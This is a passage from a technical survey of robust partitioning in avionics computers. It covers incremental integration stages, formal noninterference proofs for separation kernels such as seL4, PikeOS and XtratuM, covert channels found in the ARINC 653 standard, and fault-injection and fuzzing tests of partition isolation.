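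**Stage 1** combines the operating system and the hardware into a platform. Its tests cover partitioning, communication and health monitoring. Nobody needs to repeat them, because neither the hardware nor the kernel has changed, but the integrator has to confirm that the usage domain permits four partitions and a 10 ms window.

Fuel must also use only platform services that the existing evidence covers. If it needs a file system that no earlier application used, the supplier may have no evidence for that part of the operating system and would have to produce some. The integrator must review the platform's known defects as well, since one that did not affect the first three applications might affect Fuel.

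**Stage 2** tests a single application on the platform. Fuel's supplier runs all of Fuel's tests with the memory, window and ports that Fuel will have in service. Maintenance also returns to this stage because its window is now a third shorter, so its earlier timing results no longer apply. Its software has not changed, so results that do not depend on timing, such as whether it reads a fault message correctly, remain valid. Air Data and Display need no new tests, because their software and allocations have not changed.

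In **Stage 3**, the integrator puts all four applications together. It first confirms that the settings for Air Data and Display are identical to those in the earlier tests. It then checks the complete set of tables, including the entries that should not have changed, and measures processor load, device use and message traffic with everything running. It does not repeat the functional tests of Air Data and Display.

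In each frame, Air Data's first window now follows Fuel's instead of Maintenance's, a change that does not appear in Air Data's settings. This makes no difference here, because the kernel empties the cache at every switch. On a platform without that protection, Air Data's timing results might depend on what Maintenance used to leave in the cache, and the integrator would have to measure them again.

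Krodel and Romanski warn that a scheduling error discovered at this stage could void the authority's earlier acceptance of an operating system.

**Stage 4** connects several computers. Fuel's messages need a new virtual link on the network. If its frames are at most 200 bytes, each takes about 16 microseconds to send at 100 million bits per second. Another message could therefore be delayed by about 16 microseconds at each switch port where it waits behind one of Fuel's frames. The integrator recalculates the longest delay for every link that shares a port with Fuel's. If the new delays are within the limits the receiving applications were designed for, those applications need no new tests.

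In **Stage 5**, engineers install the system on the aircraft and test Fuel with the real sensors and wiring. The FAA expects lightning and radio-interference tests of critical systems to represent the aircraft's wiring, hardware and software, so new sensor wiring may require more of these tests. If the applicant proposes to leave out any ground or flight tests, EASA asks it to explain why in the certification plan.

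Composability justifies the saving. It means that integrating a new application does not invalidate any verified requirement of an existing one. EASA allows applicants to take credit for composability when the platform has properties such as robust partitioning. Applicants must still show that the change does not impair resource allocation, partitioning or health monitoring.

Without composability, adding an application would require retesting all the existing ones. A computer that grew from one application to ten, one at a time, would need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rounds of application tests instead of 10. The real saving is smaller, because the integrator repeats the Stage 3 checks after every addition and a new application may take resources from an old one. Spare time in the original schedule would have avoided the need to retest Maintenance.

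### Weak points in the argument

The partitioning analysis covers only the paths that someone thought to list. Tests can show that a listed protection works, but they may reveal nothing about a shared resource missing from the list. Processors make omissions hard to avoid. Krodel and Romanski point out that avionics computers use chips also designed for desktop computers and mobile phones, some with hundreds of status registers. Two platforms may also implement the same feature very differently, so engineers cannot simply copy the list from one to the other. AC 20-193 gives separate guidance for multi-core processors, which have more such paths to find.

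Even for the paths on the list, the evidence about time is weaker than the evidence about memory. Krodel and Romanski concluded that verifying time partitioning was "difficult, if not impossible". The obstacle is worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest time a piece of software can take to run on given hardware. An application's WCET includes the operating system services it calls, whose duration can vary. For example, changing a task's priority may require searching a queue, which takes longer when more tasks are waiting. The 2008 handbook draws on interviews and existing guidance, not new measurements, so it is better evidence of what practitioners found hard than of how large the timing errors were.

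A tool that checks the tables can find overlapping memory regions, but it cannot detect that the integrator has connected Fuel's port to the wrong computer unless someone has specified the right one.

The argument also relies on what application suppliers declare about their software. The integrator may know little about how Fuel works internally, and Fuel's supplier may keep the detailed evidence on file for the authority instead of giving it to the integrator. A supplier can also make an honest mistake in its declaration, because WCET is hard to determine.

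A wrong declaration does more harm when the platform does not enforce the declared limit. If Fuel needs 12 ms and its supplier declares 10 ms, the timer still ends Fuel's window on time, and only Fuel and the applications that use its data are affected. But if Fuel's sensor hardware sends more interrupts than the supplier declared, and the kernel does not limit them, Air Data loses processor time. A guarantee that depends on an accurate declaration is therefore not fully robust.

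All this evidence addresses faults more than deliberate attacks. EASA calls DO-297's cybersecurity material "not adequate" and tells applicants to use the security standards that apply to their project instead. The FAA's draft AC 20-170A also calls the material "not adequate". The FAA's 2013 circular has a chapter on topics missing from DO-297, but the chapter does not cover security.

Partitioning stops some attacks, since the memory management unit blocks a malicious write just as it blocks an accidental one. However, an attacker can search for an unlisted path that a faulty program would reach only by accident. An attacker may also want only to read another application's data, and the avionics definition of space partitioning does not rule out such reads.

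## Mathematical proofs that partitions do not interfere

Unlike testing, a proof can cover all the software that might run in other partitions alongside an application. Engineers write a mathematical model of the platform, define isolation in terms of that model, and show that no sequence of actions can violate isolation. A theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical arguments, verifies every step. The conclusion holds however faulty the other software is, as long as the real platform behaves like the model.

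### Deleting a neighbour's actions

The usual definition of isolation is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed for computer security in 1982. A machine satisfies it if, in every run, each observer's outputs would stay the same without the actions of parties that are not allowed to influence that observer.

Rushby treats the machine as an automaton that moves from state to state as the parties act. Let *s*₀ be the starting state, α a sequence of actions, and run(*s*₀, α) the state they lead to. For an observer *v*, purge(α, *v*) is α without the actions of parties that may not influence *v*. Noninterference requires that

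out(run(*s*₀, α), *a*) = out(run(*s*₀, purge(α, *v*)), *a*)

for every sequence α, every observer *v* and every action *a* that *v* might perform next. Here out(*s*, *a*) is the output of action *a* in state *s*.

If two runs differ only in the actions of parties forbidden to influence the observer, purging those actions leaves the same sequence, so the observer's outputs are the same in both runs. This is the Alternative Gold Standard without its timing requirement, because the formula includes the order of actions but not when they happen.

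There are infinitely many runs to check, so provers use unwinding, which replaces the formula with conditions on single steps. They first choose which part of the state each party can see. Three conditions must then hold for every observer *v*:

- Output consistency: if two states look the same to *v*, an action by *v* produces the same output in both.
- Step consistency: if two states look the same to *v*, they still look the same to *v* after the same action, whoever performs it.
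- Local respect: an action by a party that may not influence *v* leaves *v*'s view unchanged.

Comparing the full run with the purged run step by step shows why these conditions are enough. If the next action belongs to a party that may influence *v*, it occurs in both runs, and step consistency keeps the two states alike for *v*. If it belongs to any other party, it occurs only in the full run, and local respect keeps the states alike for *v*. The final states therefore look the same to *v*, and by output consistency *v*'s next output is the same in both runs.

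### A register that leaks

Suppose that Display and Maintenance take turns on a processor with one register, *r*, and that neither may influence the other. The kernel keeps a copy of *r* for each partition, *d* for Display and *m* for Maintenance. When a window starts, the kernel loads *r* from that partition's copy, and when the window ends it saves *r* back. Display's program adds 1 to *r* and outputs the result. Maintenance's program adds some number, here 5. All three values start at zero, and each window counts as one action.

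Now suppose that a second, leaky kernel saves the register but forgets to load it.

| Windows | Display's outputs, correct kernel | Display's outputs, leaky kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance, Display, Maintenance, Display | 1, 2 | 6, 12 |
| Display, Display (Maintenance purged) | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

With the correct kernel, let Display's view be *d*. Display's output is always *d* + 1, so it depends only on *d*. Display's window raises *d* by 1 and Maintenance's window does not change it, so two states with equal *d* still have equal *d* after either window. Maintenance changes only *m* and *r*, which are outside Display's view. All three conditions therefore hold, and the same reasoning with *m* as Maintenance's view shows that Maintenance is protected too.

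Output consistency fails with the leaky kernel. Two states with *d* = 0 are the same in Display's view, but Display outputs 1 if *r* is 0 and 6 if *r* is 5. Adding *r* to the view restores output consistency but violates local respect, because Maintenance changes *r*. No view can satisfy all three conditions, because together they imply noninterference, which the runs in the table violate.

A test in which Maintenance happened to add 0 would have passed on the leaky kernel. The failed proof reveals the leak whatever number Maintenance adds and identifies the register responsible.

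### Messages between partitions

If the policy lets Air Data influence Display at all, the simple purge keeps all of Air Data's actions, including stray writes. Treating the message port as a third component solves this. Air Data may influence the port, and the port may influence Display, but Air Data may not influence Display directly. Security researchers call such a policy intransitive.

The purge now keeps an action by Air Data only if the port acts later and could pass on its effect. Suppose Air Data writes an altitude, the port delivers it, and Air Data writes again before Display reads. The purge for Display deletes the second write because no delivery follows it. If that write had also corrupted Display's memory, deleting it would change Display's output and expose the fault. The purge keeps the first write, so it would not expose corruption during that write in this run. But the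 requirement covers every run, including one that stops before the delivery, and there the purge deletes the first write too.

Step consistency must also change, because a delivery alters Display's view according to what the port holds. Two states that are alike for Display stay alike after a delivery only if they are also alike for the port. Thomas Haigh and William Young developed an early version of these rules, but one of their unwinding conditions was wrong. Rushby later published corrected conditions with a formal proof, though he found the extra party an artificial way to describe partitioning.

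### Comparing one computer with several

In *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, a study for NASA, Di Vito (1998) compared the shared computer with an imaginary federated system that runs the same software. He considered plain noninterference too strict for applications that communicate, and feared that a list of exemptions might allow too much interference.

Let *C* be the list of commands that the shared computer executes, *D*(*C*) the list of results they compute, and *P*(…, *a*) the part of either list that belongs to application *a*. The requirement is that

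*P*(*D*(*C*), *a*) = *D*(*P*(*C*, *a*)) for every application *a*.

On the left, the applications run together and an engineer picks out *a*'s results. On the right, *a* runs alone on its own computer.

In Di Vito's example, one application reads 7 from a sensor, adds 1 and sends the answer to an actuator. Another does the same with 12. By mistake, both store their answers at memory location 1001. If one finishes before the other starts, the actuators correctly receive 8 and 13. But if the kernel suspends the first application after it has stored 8, the second overwrites the 8 with 13, and the first then sends 13 to its actuator. The first application's results are 7, 8, 13 on the shared computer and 7, 8, 8 on its own, so the equation fails. A test would reveal the mistake only if it happened to interrupt the application at that moment.

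Di Vito used the theorem prover PVS to prove the requirement for three designs. In the simplest, each memory location belongs permanently to one application, and applications exchange no messages. The second design adds shared resources, and the third then adds communication between partitions. A further model covers the kernel's own data.

For the simplest design, the proof assumes that every command reads and writes only locations its application may use, which the memory management unit and its tables must enforce. The proof therefore shows that correct access control is enough to keep data separate, but not whether a particular kernel and processor provide it. Di Vito excluded time partitioning from the model.

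### Rockwell Collins's invariant performance

SRI International's *Formally Verified Hardware Encapsulation Mechanism for Security, Integrity, and Safety* (2002) describes a project in which Rockwell Collins engineers extended the argument to the hardware. Their requirement, which they called invariant performance, turns the Alternative Gold Standard into a formal contract with application developers, who can then verify their software independently on a shared platform.

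David Greve and Matthew Wilding proved that partitions do not interfere in a model called Schultz, which consists of a small kernel and its protection hardware on an enhanced AAMP-FV processor. An earlier project had verified the AAMP-FV's microcode, the built-in program that carries out each instruction. The new proof needed 900 subproofs and covers time slices as well as memory.

Few other proofs reach that far, partly because of the choice of processor. Rockwell Collins could model a simple processor of its own design in detail, but Rushby pointed out that commodity processors are built for speed and features, which makes their protection mechanisms harder to specify.

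The engineers also addressed the risk that a model might not match the real circuit. For a later processor, the JEM2, they wrote executable models, ran test programs on them, and connected the model of the partitioning unit to a circuit simulator. These checks are tests, so they can miss differences that the test programs don't exercise.

### The seL4 kernel

Formal models of kernels are much more common than proofs about the code that runs. *seL4* (2013), by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, provides such a proof for all 8,830 lines of C code in seL4, a general-purpose kernel. Integrators can configure seL4 as a separation kernel, a small operating-system core whose main job is to keep partitions apart.

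The seL4 proof establishes nonleakage, a relative of noninterference. If two states of the machine differ only in data the observer may not learn, and both run for the same number of steps, the observer's view must be the same in both at the end. The definition does not delete other partitions' actions from the run, because seL4 runs its partitions in a fixed rotation that every partition may know. An observer may count the other partitions' turns but must not learn what they did in them.

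The proof builds on earlier work, which took about 25 person-years and showed that the C code does only what an abstract specification permits. Murray and colleagues proved nonleakage for the specification and then showed that it also holds for the code. The result carries over only if the specification leaves no visible choice open. If it allowed a call to return either 0 or 1, the code could return a value that depended on another partition's secret and still satisfy the specification. Removing such choices took 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

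The attempt also exposed paths that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel destroys an object when the last reference to it is deleted, so deleting a reference has a different effect if another partition still holds one, and that difference carries information. The team solved this by requiring a spare copy of every reference that crosses a partition boundary, stored where no partition can delete it.

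Integrators using the kernel must also disable all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers have to poll. The proof assumes that the hardware, boot code and assembly code are correct, and that no device uses direct memory access. seL4's current list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, is slightly shorter. On some processors, a tool now checks the compiled program against the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

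### Kernels that came before their proofs

PikeOS is closer to aircraft practice because it is part of certified components on the Airbus A350 and A400M. In *Proving Memory Separation in a Microkernel by Code Level Verification*, Baumann, Bormer and colleagues verified the part of the PikeOS kernel that allocates memory. They proved that a thread can obtain or return memory only within its own partition, and that these operations never change which partition owns which memory.

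From there, they used a pen-and-paper argument with seven assumptions to conclude that all memory accesses in the kernel respect the partitions. One assumption is that the rest of the kernel accesses only the current partition's memory. They had verified some of that code too, but relied on the design and inspection for the remainder. The machine-checked result is therefore much narrower than the final theorem.

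The European Space Agency wanted to know whether a customer could publish a specification and then have a supplier's existing kernel proved against it. Sanán, Butterfield and Hinchey (2014), in *Separation Kernel Verification*, tried this with XtratuM, an open-source kernel of more than 10,000 lines. They modelled the specification in over thirty files for the theorem prover Isabelle. Modelling the code was harder, because the translation tool accepted only a restricted form of C. They found 14 incompatibilities and rewrote the affected code by hand, so someone would also have to verify the rewriting.

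By the end they had translated the kernel's data definitions and scheduler, and explored some proofs. They left the proof that the code satisfies the specification for future work, and expected complete verification to take years. The work was difficult partly because the code and the specification had been developed separately. For instance, the specification described tables as mathematical functions, while XtratuM split the same information among several arrays and lists.

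### Leaks in the ARINC 653 standard

A kernel can follow ARINC 653 exactly and still fail the unwinding conditions. In *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017) modelled a major part of the standard for single-core processors and tried to prove the conditions for each service. They found six covert channels, or unintended paths for information, three of which are in the standard itself.

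One of these involves queuing ports, which must not lose messages. When the receiver's queue is full, messages back up and the sender's next call returns an error. The receiver can therefore signal to the sender by choosing whether to read its messages, even though the connection should carry data only from sender to receiver. Zhao and colleagues found this channel in all three kernels whose source code they reviewed: VxWorks 653, XtratuM and a research kernel called POK. The channel also matters for safety, because a receiver that stops reading changes the results of the sender's calls.

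They closed the channel in their own model by letting full queues drop messages. That is reasonable when the goal is secrecy, but on an aircraft a lost fault report could do more harm than a signal sent backwards.

Another channel arises because the standard does not require the kernel to check that a port belongs to the partition using it. A program that guesses another partition's port number can use that port. On the invented computer, Maintenance could then send Display a false altitude through Air Data's port, even though the tables give Maintenance no port. A corrupted port number might have the same effect by accident. The services that manage processes have a similar gap. Zhao and colleagues found both gaps in version 2.2 of VxWorks 653, but not in the other two kernels. The kernel can close both gaps by checking ownership on each call.

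The remaining three channels depend on design choices, such as numbering all partitions' ports from one shared counter. The whole analysis took about 12 person-months, far less than seL4's verification, because it checked the code against the model by manual review instead of proof.

### Safe but not secret

Security researchers invented noninterference, and a platform can violate it and still be safe. Rushby's argument about shared scratch memory also applies to registers that the kernel leaves uncleared when it switches partitions. These registers are harmless if each partition restarts from a fixed point in every window and never relies on their initial contents. Not restoring them saves the kernel time, but it must still restore a few registers, such as those that control memory access.

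If Display's program in the leaky kernel example is changed to set *r* to a value of its own before using it, Maintenance can no longer affect Display's output, so an avionics engineer could accept the design. A security analyst would still reject it because security analysis, unlike avionics partitioning, trusts no application, and a malicious program in Display's place could read the 5 that Maintenance left in *r*.

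The avionics engineer's conclusion depends on the restart. If the kernel could suspend Display mid-calculation, Maintenance might overwrite *r* before Display resumed, and Display would continue with the wrong number.

Safety requires stricter control of timing than security does. Security engineers often tolerate a timing channel if it leaks data slowly enough, typically below 10 bits per second, and they may add random delays to slow the leak. In a partitioned aircraft computer, any timing channel means that one application can change another's timing, and random delays would make that timing even less predictable.

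Rushby also doubted that partitioning needs such a subtle definition. A stray write happens at one moment in a single run, whereas noninterference is defined by comparing runs. This makes noninterference awkward to prove, because adding detail to a design can destroy it even when the detailed version meets the original specification.

### Hardware and configuration outside the model

A system with a finished proof can still leak data through a register. Murray and colleagues describe a hypothetical version of seL4 for a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads. If the programmers forgot to clear these registers at a partition switch, data would leak, but the proof might still hold because the model doesn't include them.

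Registers of this kind complicated the recent extension of the proofs to 64-bit Arm processors. The verification company Proofcraft announced in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* that it had finished the proof of confidentiality. Barry (2026), an engineer there, explained that the registers for floating-point arithmetic and virtual processors may keep their contents when the kernel switches tasks, so his team needed new proof techniques to include them. A new type of processor can therefore require new proof work even when the kernel's design stays the same.

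Physical faults are also outside the model. If radiation flips a bit in memory, the proof no longer applies to the kernel's behavior, so platforms still need error detection and tests of how they respond to faults.

Configuration is a separate weakness. The seL4 theorem applies only if the machine starts in a state that matches the integrator's policy. Further proofs can establish that match, but neither they nor a tool that checks the tables can show whether the policy is right for the aircraft.

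### Proofs about time

Most of these proofs barely cover timing. Two of the kernels, seL4 and XtratuM, had a known fault that let a partition overrun its window by making a system call just before the window ended, because the kernel finished the call before responding to the timer. A kernel could prevent this by refusing calls near the end of a window. The cut-off would depend on the longest time a call can take, which has to be calculated separately from the noninterference proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report such an analysis for seL4's compiled code.

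Caches are harder to deal with because ordinary memory accesses change them. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) shows how a program can infer which part of memory another program has used by noticing that one of its own accesses is unusually slow. The same delay could make a flight application late.

*Time Protection* (2018) argued that operating systems should prevent such effects just as they protect memory, and tested a version of seL4 that did so on Arm and x86 processors. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) then argued that a proof was possible if the hardware satisfied a suitable contract, under which the kernel could divide or reset every component whose contents affect speed. The proof would only have to show that the time each access takes does not depend on anything another partition did, without calculating that time.

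*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formalised this approach and linked it to seL4's existing proofs. One difficulty is that those proofs compare what the specification and the C code compute, but do not cover which addresses the code touches. Two programs can produce the same result but leave different data in the cache. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, worked on carrying limits on memory use from the specification to the code. Nair (2025), in *Updating L4v Invariants to Aid Time Protection Proofs*, revised facts about the kernel that the timing proof would need. The proof was still unfinished in September 2026, when Sison reported on its progress in *Where are we with Time Protection?*

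## Tests that inject faults into one partition

A proof applies to a model of the platform, so engineers also test the real kernel and processor. The basic isolation test compares two runs. In the reference run, every application behaves correctly and the engineers record the outputs. They then repeat the run with the same inputs but make one partition misbehave. Isolation has failed if another partition's outputs change, the kernel crashes, or the kernel's data change unexpectedly.

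Engineers could run the invented computer twice, once with the healthy Maintenance and once with a program in its place that writes to random addresses, and give Air Data the same recorded sensor values both times. Display should show the same altitudes at the same times in both runs. In the notation of the amended Alternative Gold Standard, this test compares *B*(*x*, *m*, *n*) with *B*(*x*, *m*, *n*′), where *n* is the healthy Maintenance and *n*′ is the faulty one. One difference disproves the equation, while a match supports it only for that pair of neighbours and those inputs.

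*Study of Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Real-Time Operating Systems (RTOS) in Aviation Applications* (Halwan and Krodel, 2002), a report for the FAA, recommends that operating system suppliers test with a misbehaving program, which it calls a rogue application. Its sample test plan includes tasks that write outside their own memory, overflow their stacks, raise their own priority, request memory in an endless loop and pass illegal values to the kernel.

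### A probe job and its neighbours

Obermaisser and Leiner, in *Temporal and Spatial Partitioning of a Time-Triggered Operating System*, applied this pattern to a real-time version of Linux. They tested whether adding a scheduler with fixed time slots would let it isolate several car functions on one computer. A "probe job" and two "reference jobs" ran in a schedule that repeated every 2 ms, and the probe job injected a fault two seconds after start-up. The computer recorded when each job started and stopped. It also calculated checksums of memory that should not change, so a stray write would show up in the next round.

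Memory protection worked. When the probe job tried to use the kernel's memory or another job's private memory, the operating system terminated it, and the reference jobs' timing and checksums stayed the same. The reference jobs also stayed on schedule when the probe job crashed.

The probe job caused the failures by using services that the operating system offered to every job. It could look up another job's shared memory by name, then overwrite or free it. It could also overwrite another job's data in a shared heap, a pool from which programs request memory as they run. When it raised its own priority above the scheduler's, the scheduler could no longer interrupt it, and every job on the computer stopped. An ARINC 653 kernel prevents this last failure because a process's priority applies only within its own partition.

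Obermaisser and Leiner had predicted all of these failures by studying the services beforehand, so their experiment only confirmed weaknesses they already suspected. They concluded that this version of Linux was unsuitable for mixing functions of different criticality, and proposed removing every call that could affect partitioning.

### Flipped bits in µC/OS-II

In *Experiences from Verifying a Partitioning Kernel Using Fault Injection*, Barbosa and Karlsson (2009) found unpredicted faults in a kernel they had extended to isolate applications. The original kernel, µC/OS-II, is a small real-time kernel that does not protect applications from one another. Barbosa and Karlsson added memory protection and a way to delete a faulty partition while the others kept running.

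The kernel had no time partitioning and always ran the highest-priority ready task, so a faulty high-priority task could keep the processor forever. The tests therefore injected faults only into a low-priority task and checked the results of a high-priority one, which the low-priority task should never have been able to disturb.

Both tasks repeated the same signal-processing calculation. In each run, a test tool was set to stop the low-priority task at a randomly chosen instruction, flip one bit in one of the task's registers and let it continue. The instruction was chosen without advance information about which ones would run, so most runs never reached it, and only 67 of the 284 injected a fault. The runs averaged 85 seconds each and took almost seven hours in total.

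In 64 of the 67 runs, the high-priority task's results were correct. In one run the kernel crashed, which also stopped the high-priority task. In the other two, the kernel kept running but the high-priority task produced wrong results.

The crash began when a bit flipped in the low-priority task's stack pointer, the register that holds the address of a program's temporary data. The flip moved that address by 64 MB, into unused memory. Before the task tried to write there, the kernel switched tasks. µC/OS-II saves a task's registers at the address in its stack pointer, so the kernel made the bad write. The kernel's designers had treated any memory error in the kernel as unrecoverable, so the whole system stopped. If the task had made the write, the MMU would have blocked it and the kernel would have deleted only that task.

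This way of saving registers was harmless in the original µC/OS-II, which was not meant to isolate anything, but in a partitioned kernel it let an application choose where privileged software would write. Barbosa and Karlsson made the kernel check that the stack pointer lies within the task's own stack and leaves enough room for the registers. They then tested the corrected kernel with a short program that set the same bad address and waited for a switch, and the kernel passed.

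The two wrong results had a simpler cause: the start-up code mistakenly let tasks write to a shared library of arithmetic routines, which they should only have been able to read and execute. The flipped bits corrupted addresses that the low-priority task was about to write to, and the writes landed in that library. Barbosa and Karlsson removed the write permission. A tool that compares the memory tables with the requirements, like the one Cheptsov and Khoroshilov built, could have found this error without running any application.

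The 67 injected faults exposed two flaws, which is a high rate, but the kernel was an experimental prototype, so the result is weak evidence about certified products. Barbosa and Karlsson also noted that random bit flips resemble the effects of radiation more than programming mistakes, although a partition has to contain both. They compared the values of the high-priority task's outputs but not their timing, so a correct output that arrived late would have passed.

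### Invalid calls to XtratuM

A partition can also reach the kernel by calling one of its services. In *Separation Kernel Robustness Testing*, Grixti, Sammut and colleagues (2016) tested this route on XtratuM, the separation kernel that Sanán and colleagues had tried to verify. They ran the kernel on a simulated computer with the software of EagleEye, the European Space Agency's reference design for an Earth-observation satellite. Five partitions shared a major frame of 250 ms, and one of them made a chosen kernel call at least once per frame.

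The values came from a short list for each type of data. For a signed integer, the list held the smallest and largest possible values and −16, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 16. For an unsigned integer, it held 0, 1, 2, 16 and the largest value. A program then generated every combination for each service. The call that resets a partition takes one signed and two unsigned integers, so these lists give

8 × 5 × 5 = 200 tests.

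Grixti and colleagues deliberately included some values that are valid for some calls. If every value were invalid, a kernel might reject a call because of the first value and never use the second, so a fault in how it handles the second could stay hidden.

The campaign ran 2,662 tests on 39 of XtratuM's 61 services and produced nine failures, all in three services.

| Service | Invalid input | Result | Failures | Fix |
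|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the system | A mode other than 0 or 1 | The whole system restarted | 3 | Reject invalid modes |
| Set a timer | An interval of 1 microsecond | The kernel halted on one clock; the simulator crashed on the other | 2 | Reject intervals under 50 microseconds |
| Set a timer | A negative interval | The kernel reported success | 1 | Reject invalid intervals |
| Run a batch of calls | Invalid memory addresses | The kernel tried to run the batch and caused memory errors | 3 | Remove the service temporarily |

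Grixti and colleagues used a severity scale with five classes. A catastrophic failure crashes the system, a restart failure hangs a task and an abort failure terminates it. In a silent failure the kernel reports no error when it should, and in a hindering failure it reports the wrong one. They placed all nine failures in the first three classes but did not count each class separately. The negative interval seems to be a silent failure instead, because the kernel accepted it and reported success.

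The kernel halt is the most serious result for isolation, because setting a timer is a standard service, not reserved for privileged partitions. The timer expired again before the kernel had finished handling the previous expiry, so the handler kept interrupting itself until its stack overflowed. One badly chosen number therefore stopped all five partitions. The unexpected restarts matter less, because only a privileged partition may call the service that caused them, and it can already restart the system with a valid call. Grixti and colleagues ran all the tests from the satellite's one privileged partition, so an ordinary partition might not be able to cause every failure they found.

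Grixti and colleagues also worked out that a partition could use the batch service to delay the switch to the next partition, by filling a batch with slow calls. This could make XtratuM's known overrun at the end of a window much longer.

XtratuM's developers had missed all nine failures in their own testing, which is good evidence that the method is worth using. However, its tests are poorly distributed. The three groups of services that contained the failures received only 83 tests in total, while a single memory service received 991 and passed them all. The number of tests depends on how many values a call takes, which has little to do with how much damage the call could do. Almost half of the 22 untested services take no values, so the method had nothing to vary.

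The tests could also miss a breach that caused no crash. Grixti and colleagues logged error codes, exceptions and the status of the kernel and partitions, but did not compare the other partitions' outputs with a reference run. Zhao and colleagues found that a partition in VxWorks 653 could make a call that used another partition's port. Such a call would return successfully and leave every partition running, so the logs would reveal the breach only if someone checked each return code against the manual, which Grixti and colleagues left for future work.

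### How Airbus tests its shared modules

The test suites for Airbus's shared computers began with the A380. They combine forbidden actions inside the partitions with faults from outside the computer. Peleska's *Automated Test Suites for Modern Aircraft Controllers* describes two phases, in which engineers first test the hardware, operating system and configuration, and then the applications.

*Model-Based Testing for the Second Generation of Integrated Modular Avionics* (Efkemann and Peleska, 2011) describes the first phase, the "bare module test", in which every partition contains the same small test program instead of a real application. A test bench sends each program instructions over the network specifying which operating system call to make and with what values, and the program sends back the result. One partition can therefore write to a port while the bench checks what another receives.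 Robustness tests attempt to break the separation between partitions and pass only if every attempt fails. "Configured module tests" use the same programs with the configuration tables intended for the aircraft.

Verified Systems built a test bench for IMA modules with Airbus. According to the company's page *IMA Module OS and Configuration Testing*, the test suites provoke stack overflows, timing violations and forbidden reads and writes, then check how the operating system responds. Additional hardware injects external faults with millisecond precision, so a fault can coincide with a particular call or device access. Airbus first used the bench to gain confidence in the A380's new modules. Engineers now also use it to check new configurations for A380 and A350 modules whenever the applications' needs change.

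Writing such tests by hand was slow and error-prone, so Efkemann and Peleska developed a tool that generates them from diagrams. An engineer draws one test for a type of port, and the tool produces the code to repeat it on every port of that type. If the engineer gives a range of values for a setting, the tool creates several configurations. It limits their number by changing several settings at once instead of trying every combination. Three settings with four values each could need only 4 configurations instead of 64, but the tests might miss a fault that appears only with one combination.

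Verified Systems does not say how many tests the modules failed or what the failures were. Its page is evidence that Airbus tests isolation by provoking violations, but does not show how well the modules isolate partitions.

### Searching for inputs automatically

Fuzzing replaces the engineer's list of bad values with inputs that a program generates. Many fuzzers record which parts of the target's code each input reaches, and build new inputs from those that reached new code. *GUSTAVE* (Duverger and Gantet, 2019) adapted this method to embedded kernels at Airbus. Its example was POK, one of the kernels in which Zhao and colleagues had found a covert channel.

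GUSTAVE converts the fuzzer's random bytes into a program that makes a series of system calls, and runs it as one application on a simulated computer. Grixti and colleagues chose one call at a time, whereas a series can expose faults that depend on earlier calls.

Kernel failures are hard to recognise. If an application writes to forbidden memory, the kernel stops it and the fuzzer can record a crash. But if a bad system call makes the kernel itself write to that memory, there is no software with higher privileges to stop it. Duverger and Gantet therefore made the simulator check whether the kernel respected the memory boundaries.

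A fault may also appear only after the system has run for some time. *IRIS* (2023) presents a tool for finding such faults in hypervisors, programs that run several operating systems on one machine. It records how a real operating system interacts with the hypervisor and replays the recording to reach a realistic state, from which a fuzzer can submit corrupted inputs. The replays reproduced 92.1 to 100 percent of the original runs' code coverage. Coverage measures how much code a test executed, but not whether that code kept the partitions apart.

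*Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) proposed a common framework for all these methods, because safety and security standards require isolation but give evaluators little guidance on how to test it. Test partitions would run the fuzzers, fault injectors or hand-written tests, while regular partitions did representative work. A monitor would check whether the tests affected the regular partitions' operation, changed their data or exposed their secrets. Another program would generate the tests, restart the system after crashes and keep the logs. The framework would also link each test to a protection mechanism and to the certification requirement that the mechanism satisfies.

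The monitor would be the main advance on the XtratuM experiment, since it could detect a successful call that had also changed another partition's data. It would use processor time, so Cesarano and colleagues would disable it after testing. The system in service would then differ slightly from the one tested, and timing results in particular might not apply to it. Cesarano and colleagues presented only a design, so nobody yet knows how many faults the monitor would find.

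### The limits of a fault list

The flaws a test can reveal depend on which faults its designers choose and where they inject them. The XtratuM tests could not have found the stack-pointer flaw in µC/OS-II, because a stack pointer is not one of the values passed in a call. Random bit flips would be very unlikely to produce a valid timer request with an interval of 1 microsecond. Neither method puts much load on shared memory, because doing so requires programs written for that purpose.

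The location of an injected fault also affects what a test shows. Cinque, De Simone and Marchetta (2022), in *Certify the Uncertified*, tested Jailhouse, an open-source hypervisor, on a board with two processor cores. Linux ran on one core and a small real-time operating system on the other. In one set of tests they flipped a register bit once in every 100 calls to a hypervisor routine that served the real-time partition, and about 30 percent of the tests crashed the whole system. The flips occurred while the hypervisor's own code was running, so they represent hardware faults in the most privileged software and don't show that a faulty application could crash its neighbours. Such hardware faults still matter under EASA's broader definition of robust partitioning.

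More severe faults sometimes left the real-time partition completely inactive while Jailhouse reported that it was running. A test that relied on the hypervisor's status report would have passed, so testers need to check the partitions' output.

Halwan and Krodel wrote that no set of tests could cover an operating system completely in a practical amount of time, so an untried input may still break the isolation in a kernel that has passed every test. To estimate how much a test suite misses, they describe planting known faults in the kernel and counting how many the suite detects. Suppose that engineers plant 20 faults, such as a missing stack-pointer check or a writable library, and the suite finds 16 of them along with 4 faults that nobody knew about. If the suite finds unknown faults at the same 80% rate, there were 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 of them, and one remains. This estimate assumes that the planted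 faults resemble the unknown ones, but engineers cannot plant a kind of fault that they have not thought of.

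## Measuring timing interference on multi-core processors

On a single core, partitions take turns, so one can delay the next only through what it leaves behind, such as a full cache or an unfinished transfer. A multi-core processor has several cores on one chip that run programs at the same time. The cores usually share a cache, the main memory and the interconnect (the circuits that carry requests between them). When two cores try to use the same one at once, one core has to wait. Two applications can therefore slow each other down even if they exchange no data, and the memory management unit cannot prevent this because every access is permitted.

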